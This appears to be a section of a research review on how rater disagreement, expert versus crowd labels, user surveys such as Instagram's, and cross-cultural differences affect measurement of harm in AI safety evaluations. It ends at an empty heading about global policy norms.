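Raters could explain their scores in writing, and they left 5,372 comments. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that many went beyond the bias, explicit content and violence listed on the form. Fear was the most frequently mentioned emotion, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of these concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images that raters had marked as not harmful. Raters mentioned sadness 62 times and disgust only 13 times, although other raters called images "gross" or "vile".

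Poor image quality also affected judgements, even though it wasn't covered in the instructions. Some raters treated a distorted face as a drawing error, while others found it disturbing or thought the person was in pain. One picture matched its prompt, which was for red paint over a sleeping man, but 28 raters marked it as violent, and several wrote that people would mistake the paint for blood.

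Some images that only the panel found harmful may have been badly drawn, and a better image generator would fix them without any change to the policy. Bad drawing probably explains fewer of the bias pairs, where commenters objected to what the pictures implied, for example by posing a secretary provocatively on a table or showing a set of criminals who were all Black.

Raters also differed in what they judged. The researchers had asked them to focus on the image, but some judged the prompt, and one called a prompt racist but found the image much less so. DIVE collected only one set of scores for each prompt-image pair, so nobody can separate reactions to the prompt from reactions to the image.

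The comments also suggest that third-party ratings mix feeling with opinion. A language model classified 24.4% of the comments as containing moral language, compared with 7.0% of the prompts. Comments about care, equality or purity were associated with higher harm scores. Many commenters were thinking of someone else, such as a viewer with a history of trauma. But a third of the raters left no comments and 14% left more than 20 each, so a minority of raters has a large influence on these findings.

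The gap between scores for harm to self and harm to others was smaller for women (0.22 on a scale from 0 to 4) than for men (0.36), and smaller for Black raters (0.14) than for White raters (0.34). To test whether women were reacting to pictures of women, the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related pairs, and the difference between women and men hardly changed. Removing 200 pairs about race and nationality had a similarly small effect on the difference between White raters and everyone else.

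### Experts and crowd raters on chatbot conversations

In their 2023 study of chatbots, Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with experts flagging far more than ordinary raters. In-house trust and safety experts labelled 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The study compared these "gold" labels, which researchers usually treat as the correct answers, with the majority vote of 104 US crowd raters, who each judged all of the conversations. One expert labelled each conversation and five others checked the label, according to *A Case for Moving Beyond "Gold Data" in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024).

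| | Experts said safe | Experts said unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority said safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority said unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The two labels match in 66% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.32. The experts agreed with 83% of the crowd's unsafe labels, but the crowd agreed with only 40% of the experts' unsafe labels.

However, the crowd's answers are a poor measure of felt harm. Raters answered 16 questions, such as whether the reply could lead to serious injury, contained a false theory or promoted a brand. Like the experts, they were applying criteria, but without the experts' knowledge of company policy. Crowd and experts cited company-specific guidelines about equally often but applied them to different conversations. The correlation between their answers was 0.39, compared with 0.70 for political content and 0.66 for content that could cause direct harm. Much of the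 disagreement may therefore come from the crowd's unfamiliarity with the rules rather than from different reactions.

Bias was again a large source of disagreement, but this time the experts reported more of it than the crowd did. They cited bias over inherited attributes, such as ethnicity, about twice as often (24.6% against 11.6%). In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot said it might not be the best one to answer and asked why the user wanted to know. The experts labelled this unsafe because of bias, while 70 of the 104 crowd raters called it safe. The crowd objected more often than the experts to harmful advice and to replies in which the chatbot tolerated abuse.

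In another conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait. The experts called this unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latine raters and 59% of Asian raters, but only 44% of White raters did. A majority vote among White raters alone would have classified the conversation as a policy violation without felt harm.

These results conflict with DIVE less than they seem to. Over a third of the DIVE pairs had no unsafe label from any policy rater, so the panel had many chances to flag something the policy raters had not. The experts in the chatbot study had labelled exactly half of the conversations unsafe, which gave the crowd more unsafe conversations to miss. DIVE also asked for personal opinions on a five-point scale, while the chatbot study asked yes-or-no questions about specific faults. Neither study can show whether policy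 labels generally catch more or less than outsiders do. As in DIVE, the experts' backgrounds are unknown.

### What Facebook users reported

Social media companies hold far more data from affected users than any AI study does. Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's work on user safety and support from 2009 to 2015, told a US Senate subcommittee that well over 90% of the issues people reported in that period broke no company policy (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023). Teenagers could also say how intense an experience had been, and in half of the cases they flagged as most intense, the content looked benign to Bejar's team.

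Research on how 13- and 14-year-olds reported problems suggests a reason. According to slides published with Bejar's 2021 email, young users reported embarrassment more often than any other emotion about photos, and most only wanted someone to remove the tag with their name. A photo of a girl with her mouth full would look harmless to a reviewer but could humiliate her in front of her class. In Facebook's research, 90% of people whose posts were reported said they had not meant to upset anyone.

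The 90% figure for reports needs some caution. It is Bejar's account of internal data more than ten years old. It also covers only what people chose to report, which depends on the reporting form. When Facebook let teenagers say that someone was just being annoying, fewer reports needed a policy review. Such a change would alter the share of reports that involve a violation, even if users felt the same as before. The figure also describes only the top row of the table, since nobody reports a violation they didn't notice or mind.

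Bejar is also a critic of Meta and wants regulators to make platforms publish survey figures on teenagers' bad experiences. In August 2026 he testified at a federal trial in which four states accused Meta of hiding harm to children, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*. Meta rejected the states' claims.

### The Instagram survey

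Bejar returned to the company as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 and worked with Instagram's wellbeing team. In the summer of 2021, the team surveyed a random sample of users about bad experiences. An existing survey covered experiences that broke policy, and the new one was meant to include other causes too. It drew about 270,000 responses, according to *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, by the Japanese news outlet Tansa.

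Internal slides from Instagram (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, explain the method. The survey covered 22 issues, and each person answered questions about five of them, chosen at random. For each issue, respondents could say that it had happened in the last seven days, had happened earlier, or had not happened. Only respondents who reported a recent problem got follow-up questions, which were about one such problem and included what they had felt and for how long.

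In total, 51.6% of respondents reported at least one issue in the past week. Bejar's email describes this as about half of users having a "bad or harmful experience", which is technically accurate but easy to misread. The figure is useful as a measure of dissatisfaction but not as a rate of harm, because the 22 issues included seeing too many ads, the app crashing and posts reaching too few people. Each person answered for only five issues, so the share with at least one of the 22 must have been higher than 51.6%.

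The questions about single issues are more informative. One was, "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Bejar wrote in his email that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received them in the past week. The research team later revised this to 13%, the figure Bejar has used since. Other early figures seem to have fallen too. In the email, 21.8% of this age group had been the target of bullying, while in the slides the figures are 14.4% for boys and 8.6% for girls.

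A correction this large is a reason for caution about first results from such a survey, even one with a huge sample. Still, the corrected figure of 13% is about one in eight. The question did not define an advance, so each teenager decided what counted. This is a weakness only if the aim is to count a specific act. Among respondents of all ages who reported an advance, 68.6% said it came through direct messages and 93.8% said a stranger sent it. Reviewers probably see few of these messages unless the recipient reports them.

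Bejar estimated in his email that only 1% of people with a bad experience reported it, and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of those cases, or one removal for every 5,000 people with a bad experience. Some of the difference has an innocent explanation, since some bad experiences, such as crashes, involve no content to remove.

### The gap between the survey and Meta's violation rate

Meta's main public measure was "prevalence", the estimated share of content views that are of rule-breaking content. These figures were very low, and Bejar argued that they greatly understated the harm users experienced. Part of the gap arises because prevalence counts views and the survey counts people. Suppose one view in 2,000 is of a violating post (a prevalence of 0.05%) and each user sees 1,000 posts a week. If violations are spread at random, about 39% of users will see at least one each week.

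The rest of the gap could come from content that hurts people without breaking a rule, like the comment about the kitchen. Bejar wrote in his email that Meta did not know what share of the content people experienced as harassment, racism or misinformation broke its policies. He raised the possibility that the share was under 10% and asked the company to find out. The survey had recorded people's experiences but not the posts behind them, so its data could not fill in the two-by-two table.

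Meta disputed Bejar's account. Its spokesperson, quoted in *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), called it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between user surveys and prevalence, and said that the company acted on both. Meta also credited such surveys with leading to new features, including warnings on comments, as Ortutay (2023) reported in *Former Facebook contractor who emailed Zuckerberg about child safety concerns briefs Congress*. The company pointed out that it shows "borderline" posts, such as those containing profanity or near-hate speech, to fewer people even when they break no rule. Meta therefore limits the reach of some permitted content, but it decides what is borderline, so a user's distress would not be enough to put a post in that group.

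Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, was more dismissive, calling self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). His objection has some merit, given how far the figure for unwanted advances fell.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) have since found some similar numbers in an independent survey, *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*. In their nationally representative sample of 482 Americans aged 13 to 17, 29.1% of girls and 15.5% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the previous four weeks because of other people's posts or messages. Instagram's slides give 27.4% and 14.6% for 13- to 15-year-olds over one week. The periods, ages and platforms differ, so the figures are close partly by chance, but both surveys found that girls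 were nearly twice as likely as boys to report this. A post that makes a girl feel worse about herself may just be a friend's holiday photo, which no policy would ban.

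## When raters disagree, is it error or a real difference?

Suppose five people label the chatbot's reply to the bereaved woman, and two of them call it harmful. Those two may have misread the reply or clicked the wrong button, or they may have understood it and thought it cruel. The labels look the same either way, but a researcher should correct the mistakes and keep the real disagreements.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) name three sources of disagreement over safety labels. Raters may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's request when the instructions ask about the reply. The policy may be ambiguous, as when a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher can quote a slur. Or raters may hold different values. Training reduces mistakes and clearer wording reduces ambiguity, but a difference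 in values requires a decision about whose view counts. Majority vote, the usual way to settle disputes, treats all three alike. The sources can overlap, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

### How far written rules reduce disagreement

An experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows how much labels depend on the instructions. They randomly assigned 60 UK crowd workers to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave a personal view, and another applied detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the guidelines group, but saw only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or someone for belonging to one. All the raters were third parties, and nobody asked the people the posts attacked.

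| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 74% sounds respectable, but the kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%.

Raters in the control group had a definition to apply, yet they agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their own opinions. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views, so dataset builders who provide only a one-sentence definition may collect opinions that look like policy labels.

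The researchers chose only posts on which earlier labellers had split two to one, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher in all three groups.

The kappa of 0.78 shows that detailed rules produce consistent labels, but it is not evidence that the rules are right. A guideline that counted every swear word as hate speech would be easy to apply and might produce an even higher kappa. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount an example from research on television violence. A UCLA team focused on getting its raters to agree, and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same violence category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a label few viewers would accept.

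The kappa of 0.20 is also hard to interpret by itself, because it could come from sincere differences or from carelessness. A similar group given detailed rules labelled the same posts consistently, so carelessness probably wasn't the main cause, unless the rules also made people read more carefully.

### Why weak effects of background do not mean noise

If raters really see harm differently, their backgrounds might explain some of the difference. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 100 US adults from an online panel to each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The raters imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer to each prompt, so their scores are third-party opinions about requests, not reports of being hurt by an output. A language model wrote the prompts, and the researchers deliberately selected many borderline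 ones.

Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained about 27% of the variance in the ratings. Raters' traits, including age, education, politics, moral values and empathy, explained about 2%, or about 7% when traits were allowed to act in combination. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

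The share of disagreement that is real could be larger than the 2% of variance that rater traits explain. Much of the variance comes from nearly everyone scoring some prompts higher than others, which rater traits can't explain. Traits are also only a rough guide to opinions. Suppose half of all people find a joke about funerals harmful, and the split is the same in every group, whether by sex, age or any other trait. Traits would explain none of this disagreement, even if each person gave the same answer every time.

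A better test is whether someone's past ratings help to predict their later ones. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 100 ratings from one person and had it predict that person's other 50. Its average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. When given the whole group's average ratings instead, the model had an error of 0.254 in predicting individuals, hardly better than its 0.263 with no examples.

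Random slips in the first 100 ratings could not have helped the model predict the other 50, so it must have learned something stable about each person. Some of this may be a habit, such as avoiding the top of the scale, rather than a view about harm. The remaining error, equivalent to about 20 points on the raters' scale, is large enough that the raters could also have been quite inconsistent.

A rater's background can matter for some texts and not others, which an average over all texts will hide. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic language, using a model that allowed for each rater's general strictness. Few demographic traits then had a clear effect on their own, and in two of the datasets none did. Some combinations of rater trait and text feature did have an effect. In one dataset, the presence of hateful words affected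 older raters' scores more than younger raters'.

These patterns need checking in new samples. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of one dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) found that demographics had a weak influence on safety ratings of chatbot conversations and a stronger influence on ratings of offensiveness and politeness.

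*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's moral values and rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do. But values and habits are expensive to measure, so demographics can still be a useful substitute. The modest differences between groups in DIVE are consistent with this.

### Do experts settle the matter?

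Developers often ask experts to decide difficult cases, assuming that people with the same training will reach the same answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this assumption by asking three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences, the psychiatrists separately scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, relevance and the severity of potential harm. No patients took part, so the study recorded expert opinion, not the reactions of affected users.

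Raters agreed poorly on every quality. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and psychologists usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot conveyed its own limits.

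The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from the group average by about 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 points for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference is small, but the researchers' tests suggest that it was not due to chance between the suicide and ADHD replies.

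One psychiatrist (Rater A) scored higher than another (Rater C) in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. Careless scoring would have produced disagreements in both directions about equally often. On boundaries, Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

The researchers then interviewed all three. Rater C had given high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Rater B cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help. Averaging Rater A's 4 and Rater C's 2 gives 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

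Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because at least one expert would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. This seems right about what the psychiatrists believe, but it is less convincing as a claim about labels. Much of the dispute over boundaries was about whether a chatbot must state that it is an AI, and a sentence in the scoring guide could have settled that. The psychiatrists could then have given matching scores while still disagreeing about the rule. But somebody would have had to choose the rule, and clinical training alone did not determine which one.

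Three psychiatrists, all trained in the US, cannot represent the profession. Each scored every reply only once, so the study has no direct measure of how consistent each one was. A score that one person gives 332 times is unlikely to be a mistake, but some of the disagreement about other qualities could be error.

### Methods for separating error from difference

#### Repeat ratings

The most direct way to tell error from a real difference is to ask the same raters again. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous labels collected once, with only two possible answers, cannot distinguish random variation from lasting disagreement. Suppose half of the labels on a reply say "harmful". Every rater may be equally likely to give either answer, or half of them may firmly believe the reply is harmful and the other half that it is not. One round of labels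 looks the same in both cases, but in a second round the undecided raters would change their answers half the time, while the firm raters would repeat theirs.

The proof also supplies a measure:

D(different raters) − D(same rater) = τ / 2

The first term is the probability that two people disagree about an item, and the second is the probability that one person answers differently on two occasions. τ (tau) measures how much people's underlying views vary.

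For example, suppose 30% of people think a reply is harmful and 70% do not, but everyone gives an answer that contradicts their own view one time in ten. Two people will then disagree about 45% of the time, and one person asked twice will give different answers 18% of the time. The difference of 27 percentage points comes from lasting differences of opinion, which account for about 60% of the disagreement between people.

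Saravanan and colleagues studied choices between two options and tested the theory only on simulated data. The formula assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on the first. Real raters may repeat their first answer from memory, which would make them look more consistent than they are, so it makes sense to leave time between rounds. Some raters may also have no view. If the form forces them to choose, their guesses look like disagreement. An option to abstain prevents this.

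#### Attention checks and pilots

Repeat ratings don't identify raters who misread the instructions the same way each time, and attention checks catch only people who aren't reading. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues placed three attention checks among the items, each requiring raters to choose a score within a given range, such as 40 to 60. They excluded the 8 of 108 raters who failed any of them. This is safer than excluding people for an unexpected answer to a real item, which could remove raters who sincerely hold a minority view.

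Raters also scored a few clear-cut prompts. The harmful ones averaged 92 and the harmless ones 7, which suggests that raters generally understood the scale.

Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot to find problems with the task itself. Researchers can check whether clearer instructions would remove each disagreement. Practice rounds and short sessions also reduce mistakes. But Kraus and Kroll warn against defining a vague idea in exhaustive detail when the aim is to learn how people understand it, because rigid rules can suppress the views researchers want to record.

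#### Written reasons

A rater who explains a label may reveal a misunderstanding that an attention check would miss. *VariErr NLI* (2024) uses explanations as a formal test for label errors, on a language task unrelated to harm. Four raters explained their labels, then in a second round judged whether their own and each other's explanations were valid. The study counted a label as an error if the rater who gave it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it.

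In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, the annotators classified their own disagreements. They had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted different but equally correct answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that annotators disagreed with an answer but recognised that it rested on a valid understanding of the comment. Asking simply whether a reply is harmful would probably leave less room for different but equally correct answers.

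Writing reasons takes time, and people often cannot say accurately why they made a decision, so Oesterling and colleagues infer each rater's standards from the labels instead. They fit a simple model to one person's labels to show which kinds of content lead that person to answer "unsafe". In tests, the fitted models were more than 80% accurate on labels produced by language models. The method requires no extra work from raters, but it needs enough labels from each one.

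### How many raters an item needs

Even when every rater is careful and sincere, a small panel can give a misleading picture of what people think. Suppose 30% of people would object to an output, and researchers choose five people at random. The probability that exactly *k* of them object is

P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(5−k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from five. The probability is 13.2% for three objections, 2.8% for four and 0.2% for five. A majority therefore calls the output harmful about 16% of the time. The probability that nobody objects is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so at least one person objects about 83% of the time.

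| Raters | Majority objects | At least one objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 66% |
| 5 | 16% | 83% |
| 25 | 2% | More than 99% |

If 30% of people object to an output, a panel of 25 raters will almost certainly label it "harmless" under a majority rule and "harmful" under a rule that counts any objection. Neither label shows how many people object. Researchers can report the share of raters who objected instead, but they need many raters to estimate it well. With 100 raters, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, while a panel of five can only produce shares in steps of 20 percentage points.

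Small panels can also make careful raters look unreliable. If two separate panels of five judge this output, their majority verdicts will differ about 27% of the time, even when no rater makes a mistake or changes their mind.

The same arithmetic helps with policy labels. Suppose a reply clearly breaks no rule, but each policy rater has a 30% chance of flagging it by mistake. A majority vote among five raters will be wrong 16% of the time, and a vote among 25 only 2%. Majority voting removes random mistakes just as it removes minority opinions, so it suits policy labels much better than felt-harm labels. It does not help when most raters misread the rule in the same way.

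All these figures depend on researchers choosing raters at random from the relevant population. Kraus and Kroll recommend drawing raters from the people who will use the system, and recruiting more raters when the question is likely to divide opinion. They followed this advice when choosing between two models that would screen questions to a company's AI assistant. Eighty people who resembled the product's users judged 50 questions that one model would block and the other would allow, with about 16 people judging each question.

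The participants judged whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer, and they agreed with each other only slightly (an alpha of 0.21). On average, though, they thought most of the questions did, so Kraus and Kroll preferred the stricter model. But the participants were paid third-party raters, so their answers cannot show how a real user would feel when the assistant refused to respond.

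## How does felt harm vary across cultures, and can one policy cover them?

Most of the raters described so far live in the United States or Britain, but people in many other countries use the same chatbots. Several studies have compared how people in different countries or ethnic groups judge harmful content. The participants were paid raters or survey respondents judging material addressed to someone else, so the results reflect opinions about harm more than the experience of affected users.

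### Raters in the United States and India

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-part collection of chatbot conversations. The earlier comparison of in-house experts with a US crowd used the smaller part.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173, in India and the US | 123, all in the US |
| Groups balanced | Country and gender | Ethnicity, age and gender |
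| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 104, after exclusions |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

In both parts, raters answered yes, no or unsure to questions about specific faults in the chatbot's last reply, such as inciting hatred or taking a political side. The labels therefore record faults that raters noticed, not how they felt. A single yes was enough to label a reply unsafe, and raters had more chances to answer yes in the larger part, so the two parts' rates of unsafe labels are hard to compare.

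*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed both parts together, using a model that allowed for each rater's general strictness. Ethnicity alone had little clear effect, but it mattered in combination with other factors, such as gender and the severity of the conversation. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters rose by only 11 percentage points. However, only ten raters were Indigenous.

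Other figures also shift easily because the groups are small. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of White raters called the "lynching tree" conversation unsafe, while Wang and colleagues report 44%, a difference of two raters in a group of 25.

Neither paper settles how Indian and US raters differ. Aroyo and colleagues present results only for the US part, and Homan and colleagues' model includes ethnicity but not country, so it cannot separate living in India from being South Asian. The ratings are public, so other researchers can make the comparison, but without some raters whom the team removed as unreliable. The team treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one sign of unreliability, which is risky in a study of diverse opinions, although they checked each case by hand.

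### Which harms countries judge alike

In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries. Each person considered 33 of 66 types of harmful content, illustrated by invented posts such as one calling people from a certain country insects. Participants said how much they would fine the person who posted the content, how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, and how upsetting they found it.

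The researchers ranked severity by the two amounts of money, not by the answers about being upset. A fine partly measures blame, so someone who doesn't feel hurt could still want a scammer heavily fined. The table shows how far the countries' median ranks differed, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

| Type of content | Country ranking it most severe | Country ranking it least severe |
|---|---|---|
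| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | US (5.5) | Egypt (18.5) |
| Financial harm | Vietnam (15) | Egypt (22) |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | Egypt (15) | Turkey (42) |
| Violence | US (23) | Philippines (46) |
| Sexual content | Egypt (21.5) | Vietnam (43.5) |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | Vietnam (23) | Egypt (48.5) |
| Spam and platform abuse | Indonesia and Vietnam (56.5) | Egypt and Turkey (61.5) |

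Countries agreed most about the worst and mildest harms. All eight ranked at least one harm to vulnerable groups among the six worst, and all ranked clickbait last or second to last. They disagreed more about the middle of the list, especially marijuana sales. Their rankings of sexualised content about minors differed by up to 45 places, so countries that agree harming children is terrible still disagree about how bad some content involving children is.

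This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a harm can reach the top of the overall ranking only if most countries rank it near the top, while a harm in the middle may rank high in some countries and low in others. Jiang and colleagues stress the disagreement, but the eight countries shared much of the same order. The correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines).

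A larger study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), asked 4,309 people in 21 countries across eight regions to rate how offensive they found English social media comments. Average ratings differed between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was highest in Arab countries (1.19) and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (both 0.80), the researchers' term for a group of East and Southeast Asian countries.

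Half of the participants received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the regional differences only slightly. Detailed guidelines might have done more, as they did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same ratings, found that raters from different regions disagreed least about comments with moral language and most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. For example, most raters in four regions found a comment about abortion, same-sex marriage and "God's law" offensive, while most raters in the other four did not.

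A region's verdict on a comment may come from only three people, though. If opinion were evenly split everywhere, two regions' panels of three would still disagree half the time. The results therefore show that people disagree about comments on social groups, but they are weaker evidence that the disagreement is between regions rather than among individuals.

### Why regional averages say little about a person

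Davani and colleagues found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, while country accounted for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. By a rough calculation from the averages and spreads, a random rating from the strictest region would be higher than one from the most lenient region only about 58% of the time. The ethnic and gender differences in DIVE, measured the same way, were similarly small.

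Personal values predicted ratings better than national values did. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave higher ratings, but a country's average level of concern had no clear effect. A developer who relied on Egypt's high average and China's low one to predict whether a particular user would be offended would often be wrong in both countries. China's average may not represent the country well, since more than two-thirds of the Chinese raters were aged 30 to 50.

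In any country, some strong reactions depend on personal history. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a person with a needle phobia who sees pictures of needles in vaccine news, and someone who has lost a pregnancy and comes across posts about babies. Most people would find neither kind of content harmful, and a national policy would be unlikely to ban either. The paper concludes that a universal boundary around harmful content is inherently flawed. That is true if the boundary is meant to predict distress, but a policy can have a narrower aim, such as banning threats.

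### When language or rating habits look like culture

Researchers who compare countries must either translate their questions or use one language for everyone. Jiang and colleagues had theirs translated professionally. If the Turkish word for "upsetting" is stronger than the English one, Turkish participants will seem less upset than English speakers who feel the same.

Davani and colleagues avoided this problem by using only English and accepting only people who said they read it well. But in many countries, fluent English speakers are not typical. The comments also came from English-language datasets, so they probably include few insults specific to Ghana or Vietnam.

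North American raters chose the option "I do not understand this message" for about 6% of comments, while raters from the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa chose it for about 2%. If poor English explained the difference, North Americans would have chosen it less often than the others. Perhaps some raters guessed because they were reluctant to admit confusion, in which case they may have marked insults they didn't understand as inoffensive.

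The way people use rating scales can have a similar effect. Suppose two people hold the same view of five chatbot replies. One uses the whole scale, scoring them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The other avoids extremes and scores them 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. If researchers count scores of 4 and above as harmful, the first person flags two replies and the second flags one. If avoiding extremes is more common in one country, that country will look more tolerant.

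An open-ended scale, such as an amount of money, has no upper limit. On the five-point question, US participants in the survey by Jiang and colleagues gave child exploitation imagery an average of 4.68 and clickbait 2.48. Measured in money, the first was almost 15 times as severe. But people also use money differently, so the researchers rescaled each person's answers to the same range. This made different currencies comparable, but someone who considered all 33 types trivial would end up with the same range of scores as someone who found a few of them extremely harmful. Rescaling also sets each person's lowest amount to zero, which inflates ratios like the one above.

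To help separate these explanations, researchers can ask bilingual people to answer in both languages, which reveals wording effects, or compare how people in each country score a few clear-cut items. Subtracting each person's average score removes a general tendency to score high or low, but it also removes any real difference in how strict people are.

### Gestures that others might find offensive

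Crossing one's fingers is a wish for luck in the United States but can be an obscene insult in Vietnam. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of 25 such gestures across 85 countries, covering 288 gesture-country pairs. They told raters to consider whether a gesture could offend other people, rather than themselves, and to take account of religion, age and minority perspectives.

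This is a version of the harm-to-others question, so a label can record offense that the rater expects others to feel. A young man in Hanoi might see nothing wrong with crossed fingers but label the gesture offensive because he knows some women would object. That answer is useful to an advertiser who wants to avoid insulting anyone, but it doesn't show how many people in Vietnam would feel insulted. Raters can also report insults to groups they don't belong to, but they may repeat outdated ideas about what offends people, and DIVE's raters tended to expect more harm to others than they reported for themselves.

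The rule for combining ratings raises the count further. About five people judged each combination of gesture and country, and the researchers counted it as offensive if three chose any of the offensive labels or if just one called it hateful. If each rater had a 10% chance of choosing "hateful" by mistake, 41% of harmless gestures would be counted as offensive. Raters came from the same region as the country but not always from the country itself, so an Indonesian could judge a gesture's meaning in Vietnam.

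Measured against these labels, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 refused only 10.7% of requests for offensive gestures. The company's GPT-4o erred in the other direction, recognising 87% of the offensive gestures but correctly passing only 42% of the inoffensive ones. Newer systems have since replaced both. A stricter definition of "offensive" could also change the scores, because some combinations on the list rest on a single rater's opinion.

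### Applying one policy in twelve languages

Even if a company responds to this variation by applying one written policy everywhere, the same request can lead to different labels in different languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found this for South Asia in *IndicSafe*. They wrote 500 prompts in English, a quarter of them harmless, and had native speakers translate them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Urdu. Ten language models answered, and GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 replies using one set of written definitions.

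GPT-4o labelled 50.5% of the replies safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. Ambiguous replies were vague, incomplete or self-contradictory, so the label does not mean that people disagreed about them. The share of ambiguous replies ranged from 3% for xAI's Grok-3 to 30% for Qwen 1.5, a small, older model whose share reached 53.8% in Odia. Weak models probably write muddled Odia because they saw little of it in training.

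A model's replies to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This figure makes the disagreement look greater than it is, because a single differing label counts as a failure. If a model's reply had an 84% chance of receiving its usual label in each language, independently of the other languages, all 12 labels would match only about 12% of the time.

Some of the variation also comes from the judge, GPT-4o. Bilingual annotators checked 3,000 replies, and their chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4o was 0.64, which is reasonable but leaves room for many errors. *IndicSafe* did not record affected users' reactions, so it can show that a policy protects users unevenly but not whether Odia and Hindi speakers feel harm differently.

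### Whose norms a global policy contains

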